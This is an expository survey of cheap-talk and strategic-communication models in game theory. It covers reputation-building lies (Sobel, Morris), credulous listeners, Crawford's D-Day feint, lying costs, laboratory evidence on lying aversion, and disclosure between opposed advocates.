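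A similar calculation applies to Batesian mimicry, in which harmless animals imitate dangerous ones. Many hoverflies, for example, have the yellow and black bands of a wasp but no sting. If a sting harms a bird four times as much as a meal benefits it, the bird does best to leave banded insects alone, and the mimics are safe, as long as more than one in five is a wasp. A is fixed in the guessing game, but the number of mimics can grow because those that survive leave offspring. If they become too common, birds gain by attacking any banded insect. Faking in the mating game of Shea and colleagues settles at a similar limit.

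### Honesty as an investment

A sender whose interests oppose the receiver's has a reason to tell the truth for a while if she expects to speak again. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. A person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and she may later benefit from using that reputation to deceive.

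Two rounds of the guessing game are enough to show when she does so. The same sender speaks in both rounds, with a new coin each time. A right guess pays the receiver and an aligned sender x₁ each in the first round and x₂ each in the second. A wrong guess pays an opposed sender the same amounts. Everyone sees the coin after each round, which exposes any lie. More than half of the senders are aligned, and they tell the truth.

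An opposed sender whom the receiver trusts can lie at once. She wins x₁, but he then knows that she is opposed. The second round becomes a game of pure conflict, in which she can expect x₂/2, and her total is x₁ + x₂/2. Or she can tell the truth first, which earns her nothing in that round. He still trusts her in the second round, so she lies and wins x₂. Telling the truth first is better if

x₂ > x₁ + x₂/2, or x₁ < x₂/2.

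She is therefore honest in the first round if the second is worth more than twice as much. If A is 75% and the stakes are 1 and then 4, waiting earns her 4 and lying at once earns her 3. If the stakes are 4 and then 1, waiting earns her 1 and lying at once earns her 4.5.

| Stakes | Opposed sender's first message | Receiver's expected total | His total if lies never came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
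| 1, then 4 | True | 4.00 | 3.75 |
| 4, then 1 | False | 3.875 | 3.75 |

The receiver gains from exposure in both cases. When the stakes are rising, the sender's concern for her reputation restrains her in the first round. When they are falling, she lies straight away, and the receiver then knows whom to ignore.

When the stakes rise, an opposed sender tells the truth in the first round so that she will be believed in the second, when a lie gains her more. Her restraint prevents the small lie but not the large one. The receiver learns nothing about her from the first round, because aligned and opposed senders both tell the truth in it. He thought there was a 75% chance that she was aligned, and he still thinks so when she betrays him. When the stakes fall, a true first message proves that the sender is aligned, because an opposed sender would have lied. A good record is therefore evidence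 of good motives only to the extent that an opposed sender would have behaved differently.

The prospect of a second round also lets the receiver learn something when most senders are opposed. Suppose only 30% are aligned and the stakes are again 1 and then 4. In one equilibrium, opposed senders lie in the first round four times in seven, so 60% of first messages are true and the receiver follows them. A sender who has told the truth is then equally likely to be aligned or opposed, and he follows her second message three times in four. An opposed sender expects 3 whether she lies at once or waits until the second round, so she is willing to do either. This works for any aligned share A of at least one quarter, because the share of first messages that are true is 2A, which is then at least one half. In a single round, A would have to exceed one half.

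Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) sum up this line of research by writing that trust-building typically comes before exploitation, "which destroys trust thereafter". In their own model, the target knows who his enemy is but not whether she has a secret source of information. An enemy who has one leaves her information unused for a while to seem ignorant, and the target then acts more openly on what he knows.

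### Lies that nobody can prove

The calculation assumed that every lie comes to light. In practice, a false statement may be an honest mistake. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended Sobel's model to senders whose own information is unreliable. They found that such senders can mislead the market repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

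Suppose, for example, that the sender in the guessing game sees the coin correctly only three times in four. Aligned senders report what they saw, opposed senders report the opposite, and 75% of senders are aligned. After one wrong report, the receiver's probability that the sender is aligned falls to 50%, not to zero. A right first report would raise it to 90%. If all senders keep to these rules, a right report after a wrong one brings the probability back to 75%, so an opposed sender can lose trust and regain it.

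Reputation also restrains lies less when the speaker can deny them. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2020) ran an experiment in which experts made announcements to investors over several rounds. Investors could detect some lies afterwards but not others. When the experts had reputations to protect, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones.

### When aligned advisers lie

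In the games above, an aligned sender never damages her reputation by telling the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that she can when the bad advisers have a known agenda. Its leading example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor policy. If she says so, the policy maker may think she is racist and discount her later advice.

The same model fits a financial adviser. An investor chooses an amount between 0 and 1 to put into an asset that is equally likely to be good or bad. His loss is the squared distance between that amount and the right answer, which is 1 if the asset is good and 0 if it is bad. The adviser sees a signal that is correct three times in four, then says "buy" or "don't buy". An aligned adviser shares the investor's goal, while a biased one has stock to unload and always wants him to invest more. After the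 investor sees how the asset performs, the same adviser advises him on another one.

In the last round nobody has a reputation to protect, so an aligned adviser says what she saw and a biased one says "buy". Suppose aligned advisers are equally truthful in the first round. The biased ones must say "buy" more often than the aligned ones, because otherwise "buy" would cost them no reputation and they would always say it. It follows that "buy" lowers an adviser's reputation even when the asset does well. If half the advisers are aligned, and biased ones care equally about both rounds, a biased adviser always says "buy". The investor's beliefs are then:

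| First advice | How the asset performs | Probability that the adviser is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Don't buy | Well or badly | 100% |
| Buy | Well | 43% |
| Buy | Badly | 20% |

An aligned adviser who has seen a good sign can help the investor decide well now by telling him the truth, or lie and say "don't buy" so that he trusts her more later. With these numbers, she starts to prefer the lie when the second decision matters about twelve times as much as the first. The lie deceives the investor, but it is meant to get him to follow her advice when more is at stake, which is in his interest too.

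Once aligned advisers sometimes say "don't buy" after a good sign, the investor learns less from those words and reacts less to them. Saying them falsely then does less damage, so the lie becomes more tempting. Meanwhile, "buy" becomes stronger evidence of bias, and biased advisers begin to avoid it as well. Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough, aligned advisers have such a strong incentive to set themselves apart that all advisers end up sounding the same, and the first round conveys no information.

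A biased adviser who cares mostly about the second round may also tell the truth in the first to build her reputation, as in Sobel's model. She does this mainly when her reputation is middling. When it is very high or very low, one report changes it little, so she usually lies.

Morris weighs three effects of letting the investor remember what an adviser said. The investor gets less biased advice in the first round (the discipline effect) and learns who is biased (the sorting effect), but loses information when aligned advisers lie. Any of the three can dominate. If the first decision matters more than the second, though, there is an equilibrium in which aligned advisers stay truthful and the investor benefits from remembering.

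The aligned adviser's problem arises because the bias has a known direction. In the models of Sobel and of Bénabou and Laroque, the bad adviser wants the wrong action in both states, so no true message makes an aligned adviser look suspicious, and she can always tell the truth in equilibrium. An adviser with perfect information can also avoid the problem in Morris's model, because the investor can treat any false report as proof of bias. If aligned advisers dislike lying for its own sake, the investor is more likely to be able to tell them from biased ones.

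### Threats that both sides would rather forget

Repetition can also keep a sender honest when the receiver knows her motives. Suppose the players in Crawford and Sobel's model, with a bias of 0.1, play infinitely many rounds, with a new state each time. The receiver can threaten to stop listening forever if he catches the sender in a lie. If she cares enough about the future, she reports every state exactly, and he takes the action that is best for him.

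But carrying out the threat would hurt the receiver too, because he would have to guess the state unaided, and his expected loss would rise from zero to about 0.083 per round. Both players would then rather make up and start again, so a sender who foresees this has little reason to fear the threat. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, therefore looked for equilibria in which the players would never both prefer to return to another phase of the same agreement. They show that no such equilibrium gives the receiver close to his best possible payoff, as long as there is some conflict over actions and he has a different best action in each state.

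Only a compromise survives. The sender may tell the truth while the receiver chooses an action between the two players' ideals, at least slightly nearer his own. For example, if he set his action 0.04 above the state, he would lose 0.0016 and she would lose 0.0036, far less than the 0.031 and 0.041 they lose in the best one-round equilibrium. Or she may exaggerate while he, knowing this, acts as if he believed her. Going along with an exaggeration can be a sensible policy here, although it was a mistake for the gullible receiver in the one-round game, even though he did so well.

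The agreement still needs punishments, and the injured player must be willing to carry them out. If the sender lies, she must report truthfully again while the receiver uses her reports to his own advantage in low states and takes rather low actions in high ones. That hurts her more than him. If he breaks the agreement, she tells him little about low states and everything about high ones, and he must take the actions she prefers. Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that the players can observe each other's whole strategy after each round, but argue that little changes if the players see only the state, the message and the action.

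Repetition with a known opponent has no such benefit, because there is no gain for the two players to share.

### How much common interest is enough

A sender and receiver can also have fixed preferences that only partly agree. In one game that Shea and colleagues analyse, the players agree on the best action in one of three states. The sender reports that state honestly but uses the same word for the other two. If the receiver knew which of those two held, he could earn 10, but a wrong guess would earn him nothing. He therefore chooses an action that earns him 8 in either state and earns the sender 10. His best action for the actual state would have earned her 2.

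Godfrey-Smith and Martínez measured how often such overlaps support communication. They generated games with three states, three actions and random payoffs from 0 to 99, with 1,500 games at each level of C, their measure of common interest. For each game they searched for an equilibrium in which the receiver's actions depend on the state. A small share of games had such an equilibrium when C was zero, and the share rose steadily with C. Their algorithm can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher.

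Even with complete agreement, the share stayed below 100%, because in about one in nine such games the same action is best in every state and the receiver has nothing to learn. Common interest helps communication only if the best action depends on the state.

Every constant-sum game has C = 0, but many games with C = 0 are not constant-sum, because the players' rankings can be reversed even when their payoffs add up to different totals depending on what the receiver does.

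One of their constructed games shows what the difference allows (each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's):

| | Action X | Action Y | Action Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1, 8 | 3, 7 | 8, 1 |
| State 2 | 8, 1 | 6, 3 | 1, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 6 | 1, 5 | 5, 3 |

The sender and receiver rank the actions in opposite order in every state. But in state 1, when the action changes from X to Y, the receiver loses 1 and the sender gains 2, so their total payoff isn't constant. At one equilibrium, the sender says "red" in state 1 and "blue" in state 3, and in state 2 she says "red" four times in seven and "blue" otherwise. After "red" the receiver chooses Y. He would prefer X if he were sure of state 1, but the state might be 2, where X would give him only 1. After "blue" he chooses X five times in seven and Z otherwise.

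He earns about 5.05 on average, compared with 5 under babbling, and she earns about 3.48, compared with at most 3.33. Both gain from talking, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. The gains are small, though, and the arrangement is fragile because she could say "blue" in every state without losing anything. In the game with C = 0 described earlier, neither player earns more than under babbling.

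### Hidden teams

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another, while each villager knows only their own role. The werewolves kill a villager every night, and every day the whole group votes to eliminate somebody. The villagers win if they eliminate all the werewolves. The video game Among Us is similar, with impostors hiding among a spaceship's crew. In both games, one team wins what the other loses, but the proof that talk is useless in such games covers only two players.

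A small change to the guessing game shows how talk can matter between hidden teams. The receiver now plays with two senders, one aligned and one opposed. With probability A the aligned sender sees the coin and speaks, and otherwise the opposed sender does. The receiver can't tell which one is speaking. If the guess is right, the receiver and the aligned sender each gain 1 and the opposed sender loses 2. A wrong guess reverses these gains and losses. The payoffs always add up to zero, yet if A is above one half, the receiver follows every message, the aligned sender tells the truth and the opposed sender lies successfully, just as before.

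The two-player proof relied on the sender being able to make all messages useless by babbling, but here an opposed sender can make only her own messages useless. The aligned sender's messages still help the receiver, so he keeps listening, and the opposed sender can exploit that. The teams would count as two players only if each could pool its knowledge and act as one. Werewolves come close, but villagers can't, because they don't know who their teammates are.

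The number of players left affects how far a villager should trust what he hears. Suppose seven players remain, two of them werewolves, and one of the other six, picked at random, has learned the answer to a yes-or-no question that matters to the vote. Four of those six are villagers, so A is two thirds and the report is worth following. If the group then votes out a villager and the werewolves kill another, only two of the other four players are villagers, so A falls to one half and a single unsupported report is worth nothing. Real games are more complicated because players can compare several stories and check them against past votes.

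Both effects of reputation should appear in such games. A werewolf has reason to be helpful early and save her lies for the vote that decides the game. A villager may keep a sound suspicion to himself because a werewolf would also accuse people. Morris's aligned adviser faces a version of the same problem.

*Le Bureau des Légendes*, a 2026 paper, models a double agent whose loyalty is hidden from both sides. Two rival intelligence agencies have each coerced her into serving them. The arrangement lasts only while both agencies' beliefs about her stay within the range that makes her worth keeping. It always collapses eventually, because the agencies keep learning, the risks to her accumulate, and cooperation unravels as the final round approaches.

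## Credulous listeners and reluctant liars: the evidence from people

Some listeners are credulous and some speakers dislike lying, but the theory so far has assumed that listeners allow for a speaker's motives and that speakers don't mind lying. Credulity alone can make lying worthwhile between pure opponents. Speakers who dislike lying reveal more information, though often in exaggerated language.

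### Believers among sceptics

Suppose the sender in the guessing game has interests opposed to the receiver's, and everybody knows it. Some receivers are credulous and take every message at face value, while the rest are strategic. The sender knows the share of each kind but can't tell which kind she is facing.

If 60% of receivers are credulous, the sender lies every time. She fools all of the credulous receivers but none of the strategic ones, who do the opposite of what she says, so she wins 60% of the rounds. She would win 50% if every receiver ignored her.

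If only 40% of receivers are credulous, constant lying would win the sender only 40% of rounds, so she would switch to the truth. Strategic receivers would then start to follow her, and she would go back to lying. At equilibrium she lies half the time, and strategic receivers do the opposite of what she says five times in six. She wins half the rounds whether she lies or not, and credulous receivers win as often as strategic ones. The strategic majority protects the credulous receivers, because a sender who lied more often would lose more to the strategic receivers than she gained from the credulous ones.

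This protection disappears if she can recognise a credulous receiver. She then lies to him every time and always wins.

### Why the Allies feinted at Calais

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) used the D-Day landings to study lies between opponents. In 1944 the Allies could invade France at Calais or Normandy, and the Germans had to decide which to defend. The Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais. The Germans concentrated their defence at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

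Crawford wanted to explain why the Germans paid attention to an enemy message that was so easy to fake. He also asked why the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and attack Calais, which was the better target if undefended. In a later lecture, *Deceived while Rational* (2019), he concedes that the history was much more complex.

The game is zero-sum, so the Allies' payoff shown in the table is also the Germans' loss. The figure of 1.4 for an undefended Calais comes from Crawford's 2001 slides for *Lying for Strategic Advantage*.

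| Allies' payoff | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Calais | 1.4 | 0 |
| Attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

If both sides are fully rational, the Allies attack Calais 42% of the time, the Germans defend it 58% of the time, and the Allies earn 0.58 on average. An announcement beforehand doesn't change these numbers.

Crawford then assumes that each side comes from a population in which some players reason only a few steps ahead. Among the senders, truth-tellers announce Calais and attack it, while habitual liars announce Normandy and attack Calais. Among the receivers, believers defend the place the sender names and inverters defend the other one. The remaining players on both sides, the sophisticated ones, know how common each kind of player is and choose the best response to the whole mixture, including each other.

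Suppose 45% of receivers are believers, 15% are inverters and 40% are sophisticated. Among senders, 20% are truth-tellers, 60% are habitual liars and 20% are sophisticated. These shares are only an illustration, but they satisfy Crawford's conditions for an equilibrium in which sophisticated Germans defend Calais whatever they hear. A sophisticated sender has four possible plans:

| Announcement | Attack | Receivers who defend the wrong place | Her average payoff |
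|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated | 0.85 |
| Normandy | Calais | Believers | 0.63 |
| Normandy | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated | 0.55 |
| Calais | Calais | Inverters | 0.21 |

She therefore does what the Allies did. Attacking Calais would pay more for each receiver she fooled, but it would fool fewer of them.

A sophisticated German who hears "Calais" knows that the sender may be lying, but the lie still works on him because honest senders say the same thing. With these shares, she is equally likely to be a truth-teller heading for Calais or a sophisticated sender heading for Normandy. On average, he loses 0.5 if he defends Calais and 0.7 if he defends Normandy, so he defends Calais even though he will be wrong half the time.

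Believers lose an average of 1.04 in this example, inverters 0.28 and sophisticated receivers 0.2. Without any talk, a rational receiver would expect to lose 0.58. Sophisticated receivers lose less because the naive senders always attack Calais.

The best lie depends on how many people will believe it. If believers are three times as common as inverters and make up more than about 58% of receivers, sophisticated senders announce an attack on Normandy but attack Calais. Sophisticated receivers expect this, defend Calais and lose nothing. If sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, they randomise in a way that cancels any gain from fooling the naive. Every kind of player then earns the same as in the game without talk. This also happens in the guessing game when only 40% of receivers are credulous.

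Crawford suggests that sophisticated players would become more common as long as they did better than naive ones, but that their advantage would disappear once they were common enough. Naive players could therefore survive in the long run.

His model explains the direction of the feint with few assumptions, but one invasion isn't enough to test it. A rival account by Kenneth Hendricks and Preston McAfee doesn't assume that any players are naive. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed force between two places and the defender sees a noisy signal of the division. Moving troops affects the attack itself, so the signal can mislead a rational defender, as a bet can in poker. Crawford objects that faking an army takes far fewer resources than moving one. He adds that the two targets in their model are interchangeable, so the model can't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais rather than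 Normandy.

A truthful message can also deceive an opponent who expects a lie. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, General Cao Cao is fleeing and can take an easy main road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick to drive him on to the main road, so he takes the Huarong Road and walks into the ambush. Kongming's truthful signal worked because he had reasoned one step further than Cao Cao.

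### How naive listeners inflate everyone's language

When interests partly coincide, credulous listeners affect how far a biased adviser exaggerates. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models a stock analyst who speaks to a market. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the receivers want their action to match the state θ, and the analyst wants it to exceed θ by b. But here she cares about her listeners' average action, and the state, like a share price, has no upper limit.

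A share η of the listeners are naive and set their action equal to her number. The rest are strategic and work out the state from her usual degree of exaggeration. At equilibrium her message is

m = θ + b/η

Suppose the speaker's bias is 0.1 and 20% of listeners are naive. She reports the state as 0.5 higher than it is. Naive listeners believe her and choose an action 0.5 too high, while strategic listeners subtract 0.5 and choose the right one. The average action is therefore 0.1 above the state, which is what she wants, so she has no reason to change her message.

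Strategic listeners now learn the exact state, whereas in a fully strategic market they would get only a rough interval. Naive listeners pay for this, and they pay more when there are fewer of them:

| Naive listeners | Amount she adds | Loss to each naive listener | Average loss across all listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.20 |

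Teaching some naive investors to be sceptical therefore makes the others worse off, and in this model it also increases the total harm. That conclusion depends on the assumption that naive investors will believe any number, however absurd. Kartik and colleagues also allow for partly naive listeners, who discount what they hear, but not enough.

The results differ a little if the speaker addresses a single listener who may or may not be naive. She then exaggerates so much that a naive listener would choose an action too high even for her. Exaggerating more would move a strategic listener's action closer to the one she wants, but it would push a naive listener's action even further past it. She does this even if the listener is not naive, as long as she thinks he might be.

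Kartik and colleagues use the model to defend rules that separate a financial firm's research from its investment banking. If every investor were strategic, the analyst's bias would only make her advice less informative, and the firm would want to remove the conflict of interest on its own. When some investors are naive, the firm can profit from the conflict, so the law may have to require the firm to end it.

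Henry Blodget was an analyst at Merrill Lynch during the internet bubble. According to the regulator's complaint, which Crawford quotes, he rated the marketing firm LifeMinders favourably while Merrill Lynch was seeking its business. As the shares fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, he kept that rating but disparaged the company in private emails. He was later fined and banned from the securities industry for life.

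### When lies have a price

Lying can also have a direct cost for the sender. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives three reasons: an audit may expose a false report and lead to a penalty, falsifying accounts takes work, and people may dislike lying. The paper assumes that the cost grows faster than the size of the lie. A simple version is k times the squared distance between the claim and the truth, where a larger k means a higher cost for the same lie.

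Such a cost can stop the spiral of exaggeration that rules out exact reports in Crawford and Sobel's model. Suppose she adds v to the state and the receiver subtracts v. If she adds a tiny extra amount ε, his action rises by ε towards the one she wants, which saves her about 2bε. Her lying cost rises by about 2kvε. The two are equal when

v = b/k

With a bias of 0.1 and k equal to 0.5, she adds 0.2 and her lying cost is 0.02. Kartik and colleagues give an exact solution for states with a lower limit of 0 and no upper limit. In that solution, she adds nothing in state 0, and the amount she adds approaches b/k as the state rises.

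The receiver always recovers the true state here, so the sender bears the cost of lying without misleading him. Telling the truth wouldn't help her, because he would still subtract 0.2 and act as though the state were lower than it is. If she minded lying less, her total cost would be higher. With k equal to 0.1, she would have to add 1 to the state, at a cost of 0.1.

The exact reports also depend on the state having no upper limit. If the state can't exceed 1, the sender runs out of higher numbers to claim. Kartik shows that in the natural equilibria the receiver may learn low states exactly, while senders in the highest states all claim 1. When the penalty for lying is very large, nearly every report is close to the truth. When it is close to zero, almost every sender claims 1. Senders can still distinguish a few broad ranges by their wording, but the receiver learns only as much as in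 an ordinary cheap-talk equilibrium.

Kartik also points out that a listener who may be naive has the same effect as a lying cost. If the chance that he is naive is q, the strength of that cost is q/(1 − q), or 0.25 for a chance of 20%. Inflated but informative messages therefore don't show that the sender dislikes lying, since she might just be worried about how a credulous listener would react. The two motives lead to different messages when the listener would know the truth if he were strategic. A sender who only dislikes lying then reports the truth, because she gains nothing by exaggerating, while one who thinks he might be naive and follow her words anyway still exaggerates.

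### What people do in the laboratory

People who play Crawford and Sobel's game in experiments commonly reveal more than even the most informative equilibrium allows, which economists call over-communication. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2024) cites John Dickhaut and colleagues (1995) and especially Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006) for this finding. According to Kartik and colleagues, both experiments also found that receivers differ in how shrewdly they respond to the same message.

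Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer (2010) based a later experiment on the Blodget case, which Crawford describes in detail. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver a number from 1 to 5. The receiver then chose a number, trying to match the one the sender had seen. The sender wanted the receiver's choice to be higher than the true number by a bias of 0, 1 or 2. Because the messages were also numbers from 1 to 5, any message that differed from the true number was clearly a lie.

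| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Senders are truthful and receivers believe them | The same, with no significant departures |
| 1 | Senders reveal only whether the number is 1 | Senders exaggerated but revealed more, and receivers trusted them too much |
| 2 | Messages convey nothing and receivers choose 3 | Senders exaggerated but still revealed something, and receivers trusted them too much |

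Receivers' choices were too high even given how senders behaved, and they could have done better by discounting the messages more. The link between the true number and the receiver's choice weakened as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts, but senders revealed more and receivers believed more than the theory predicts.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a model of limited reasoning, known as level-k thinking. A level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender assumes that the receiver is at level 0, so she adds the bias to the true number. A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts it. Each further level adds or subtracts the bias once more. With a bias of 1, the model predicts:

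| Level | Sender who sees 2 says | Receiver who hears 4 chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |

A level-2 sender who sees 2 says "4", and a level-1 receiver then chooses 3, as she wants. A level-2 receiver would choose 2 and be right. A level-3 receiver would choose 1, which is worse for both of them, so a receiver can also be too sceptical.

People's choices closely matched levels 1 to 3. The model also explains why messages remain informative. A sender who starts from the truth and adds a fixed amount still reports higher numbers in higher states, until she reaches the top of the scale. But researchers are free to estimate how many people are at each level, so the model can fit many patterns. Its closer fit than equilibrium is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. The stronger evidence is that senders and receivers both depart from equilibrium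 in the directions the model predicts.

### Shallow reasoning, honesty or concern for others

People might also send informative messages because they dislike lying or care about the listener. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments in which at least one of them cannot apply.

The receivers' behaviour is one such test. Receivers discount messages too little, and shallow reasoning can explain this. A sender's conscience can make her messages informative, but it can't explain the receivers' error. Some experimenters have suggested that receivers prefer to trust people, which is harder to rule out.

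Isabelle Brocas, Juan Carrillo, Colin Camerer and Joseph Wang (2014) ran a betting experiment that involved no lies. The state was equally likely to be A, B or C. Player 1 learned only whether it was C, and Player 2 learned only whether it was A. Each then decided whether to bet. If both bet, they received the amounts in the table; otherwise each received 10.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
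| Player 1 receives | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 receives | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Suppose player 1 knows that the state is A or B. Betting seems better than passing because a bet is worth 15 on average across the two states. But player 2 knows when the state is A and won't bet then, because he would receive nothing. A bet would go ahead only in state B, where player 1 receives 5, so player 1 should pass. Player 2 can follow that reasoning. If he knows that the state is B or C, he should expect a bet to go ahead only in C, where he receives 5. He should pass too, so no bet takes place.

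Crawford reports that about half of the participants did bet. Brocas and colleagues found groups whose choices matched one, two and three steps of reasoning, and another group that matched none of these patterns. Nobody made a statement in this game, so a dislike of lying can't explain the mistake. The players overlooked that another person's willingness to bet is evidence of what that person knows. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin had proposed a related account in 2005, cursed equilibrium, in which people underestimate how much others' actions depend on what they know.

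Other experiments leave no room for outguessing a listener. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the result and receives a payment that depends on the report. She could claim the highest number, and nobody could prove she lied. Two 2019 reviews, one by Johannes Abeler and colleagues and the other by Philipp Gerlach and colleagues, found less dishonesty than purely selfish people would show. No other participant loses by the lie, so concern for a victim is also an unlikely explanation. Researchers usually attribute the restraint to a wish to be honest and to appear honest.

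But people also take account of the harm a lie would do. In the experiments Gneezy reported in *Deception* (2005), senders were less willing to tell a profitable lie if it would cost the receiver more, and this concern weakened as their own gain grew. These results fit neither of the views he contrasts in the paper, the moral view that every lie is wrong and the economist's view that people care only about their own payoffs. Senders also lied more often when they had more to gain in later experiments by Matthias Sutter, by Anna Dreber and Magnus Johannesson, and by others.

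A sender who turns down money she could get by lying may be reluctant to harm the receiver rather than reluctant to lie, and might turn it down even if no lie were needed. To separate the two motives, researchers can give people the same choice of payoffs with and without a lie. If more people take the selfish option when it requires no lie, the lie itself must put some people off.

Truthful statements are especially hard to interpret when interests are opposed. Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Marc Vorsatz found that most people told the truth in a game that gave them no incentive to. They concluded that some participants preferred to be truthful and others cared only about money. Kartik cites their work as evidence of an intrinsic aversion to lying.

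But a sender may also tell the truth because she expects the receiver not to believe it, as Kongming did. In the baseline condition of one deception experiment, 62.5% of senders who expected the receiver to follow their message lied, compared with 26.7% of those who expected him to ignore it or do the opposite. Some of the truthful senders in the second group may have been trying to mislead. Researchers who count only false statements would mistake those senders for honest ones, so they also need to ask senders how they expect the receiver to respond.

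The dislike of lying also varies with the circumstances. People are more reluctant to tell a large lie than a small one, and to break a strong promise than a weak one, which supports Kartik's assumption about lying costs. They also lie less when they can write messages in their own words. But in Charness's prisoner's dilemma, players used a ready-made form, and nearly all who promised to cooperate broke their word. A dislike of lying can therefore be too weak to prevent it when a false statement is easy to make and the other player seems likely to defect anyway.

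Fear of retaliation also discourages lying. In an experiment where receivers could pay to punish the sender after an unfavourable move, they did so more than twice as often if she had deceived them. The threat of punishment gives even a sender with no conscience a reason not to lie, as long as the receiver can discover the lie and respond.

No single explanation covers all of this evidence. Shallow reasoning best explains why listeners believe too much, even when they would earn more by discounting the message. The die-roll reports suggest that people dislike lying, because those experiments involve no strategic listener and no other participant whom a lie would hurt. Gneezy's results show that people also consider how a lie affects others. Most sender-receiver games combine these motives, so the share of true messages can't show how honest the senders are.

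### What credulity changes in a zero-sum game

A receiver in a two-player zero-sum game can protect himself by ignoring his opponent's words, but he may not do so. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, receivers followed messages even at a bias of 2, where in equilibrium they would have no reason to listen.

Credulity can be more dangerous between opponents than between people who want nearly the same thing. If a sender has a bias of 0.1 and a lone receiver takes her literally, she leads him only 0.1 away from the right action, because going further would hurt her too. An opposed sender gains from every mistake the receiver makes. The analyst addressing a mixed market falls between these cases, since she may mislead naive investors badly to shift the average.

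Opposed interests therefore make lying unprofitable only if they make listeners sceptical enough. Whether a listener keeps believing the sender depends on what he can learn from his losses. She loses her advantage if he discovers each lie and starts to discount what she says, but she can win with the same lie in every round if he never adjusts, as with a fixed listener in a training environment.

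## Opposed speakers before a third party

A credulous receiver loses to an opponent partly because nobody warns him. A second speaker who gains by exposing the first might protect him, and courts and elections rely on this idea. Two speakers compete, and a third party who wants the truth decides between them. Whether this competition helps the third party depends largely on what the speakers can prove.

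### Two advocates and a coin

Suppose the receiver in the guessing game hears two senders who have both seen the coin. One sender earns 1 if the receiver guesses heads and the other earns 1 if the receiver guesses tails, whatever the coin shows. Their payoffs always add up to 1, so the senders are in a zero-sum contest with each other.

If the advocates can only talk, he learns nothing useful. Whatever rule he uses to turn their messages into a guess, they face the same zero-sum game whether the coin shows heads or tails, because their payoffs depend only on his guess. That game has a single value v, the probability that he guesses heads at equilibrium. This probability is the same in both states, so with a fair coin he is right v/2 + (1 − v)/2 = 1/2 of the time. Letting the advocates answer each other makes no difference, since a longer exchange is also the same game in both states.

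The outcome changes if an advocate can lift the cup and reveal the coin. The advocate for heads will lift it when the coin shows heads. If she leaves it down, a sceptical receiver infers that the coin shows tails. A less sceptical receiver treats silence and unproven claims as uninformative, and guesses at random.

| Who can lift the cup | Sceptical receiver is right | Unsceptical receiver is right |
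|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 50% |
| Only the advocate for heads | 100% | 75% |
| Both advocates | 100% | 100% |

Evidence makes the contest informative, and the second advocate matters only to a receiver who doesn't draw conclusions from silence.

### Silence as bad news

The same reasoning works with more than two states. A used car is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 or $4,000. The seller knows the value and can either prove it or say nothing, and the buyer pays what he expects the car to be worth.

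| Cars whose sellers stay silent | Price without proof | Sellers who gain by proving the value |
|---|---|---|
| All four | $2,500 | $3,000 and $4,000 |
| $1,000 and $2,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 only | $1,000 | None |

Only the seller of the worst car has no reason to speak, so the buyer pays the right price for every car.

This argument assumes a sophisticated and well-informed buyer. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between informed parties may be unnecessary to bring out the relevant information if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the variables involved and what the parties want. If he lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, though it can replace his scepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

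Suppose the buyer assumes that a car without proof is an average one and pays $2,500 for it. The seller of the worst car then stays silent and gains $1,500. Now suppose a rival also knows the car's value, can prove it, and gains whenever the seller's price falls. The rival gains by proving the value of any car worth less than $2,500, and the seller gains by proving the value of any car worth more, so even this buyer always pays what the car is worth. If the second speaker also wanted a high price, the buyer would still overpay for the worst cars.

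Disclosure also works less well if the seller might have nothing to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies a seller whose test of quality is occasionally inconclusive. Suppose one car test in five gives no result and the seller can't prove that this happened. Sellers of $1,000 cars can then stay silent and pass as sellers with no result. At equilibrium the price without proof is $1,750, because half of the silent sellers have $1,000 cars and the rest have cars of average value. The seller of a $1,000 car gains $750, and an honest seller without a result loses $750 on average. A rival who could prove the test result would stop sellers from hiding it.

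### Two experts who can prove nothing

Each advocate in the coin example wants the same guess in every state, so the guesser learns nothing from what they say. But the biased sender in Crawford and Sobel's model wants a higher action when the state is higher, and a receiver can sometimes use a second such sender to check the first.

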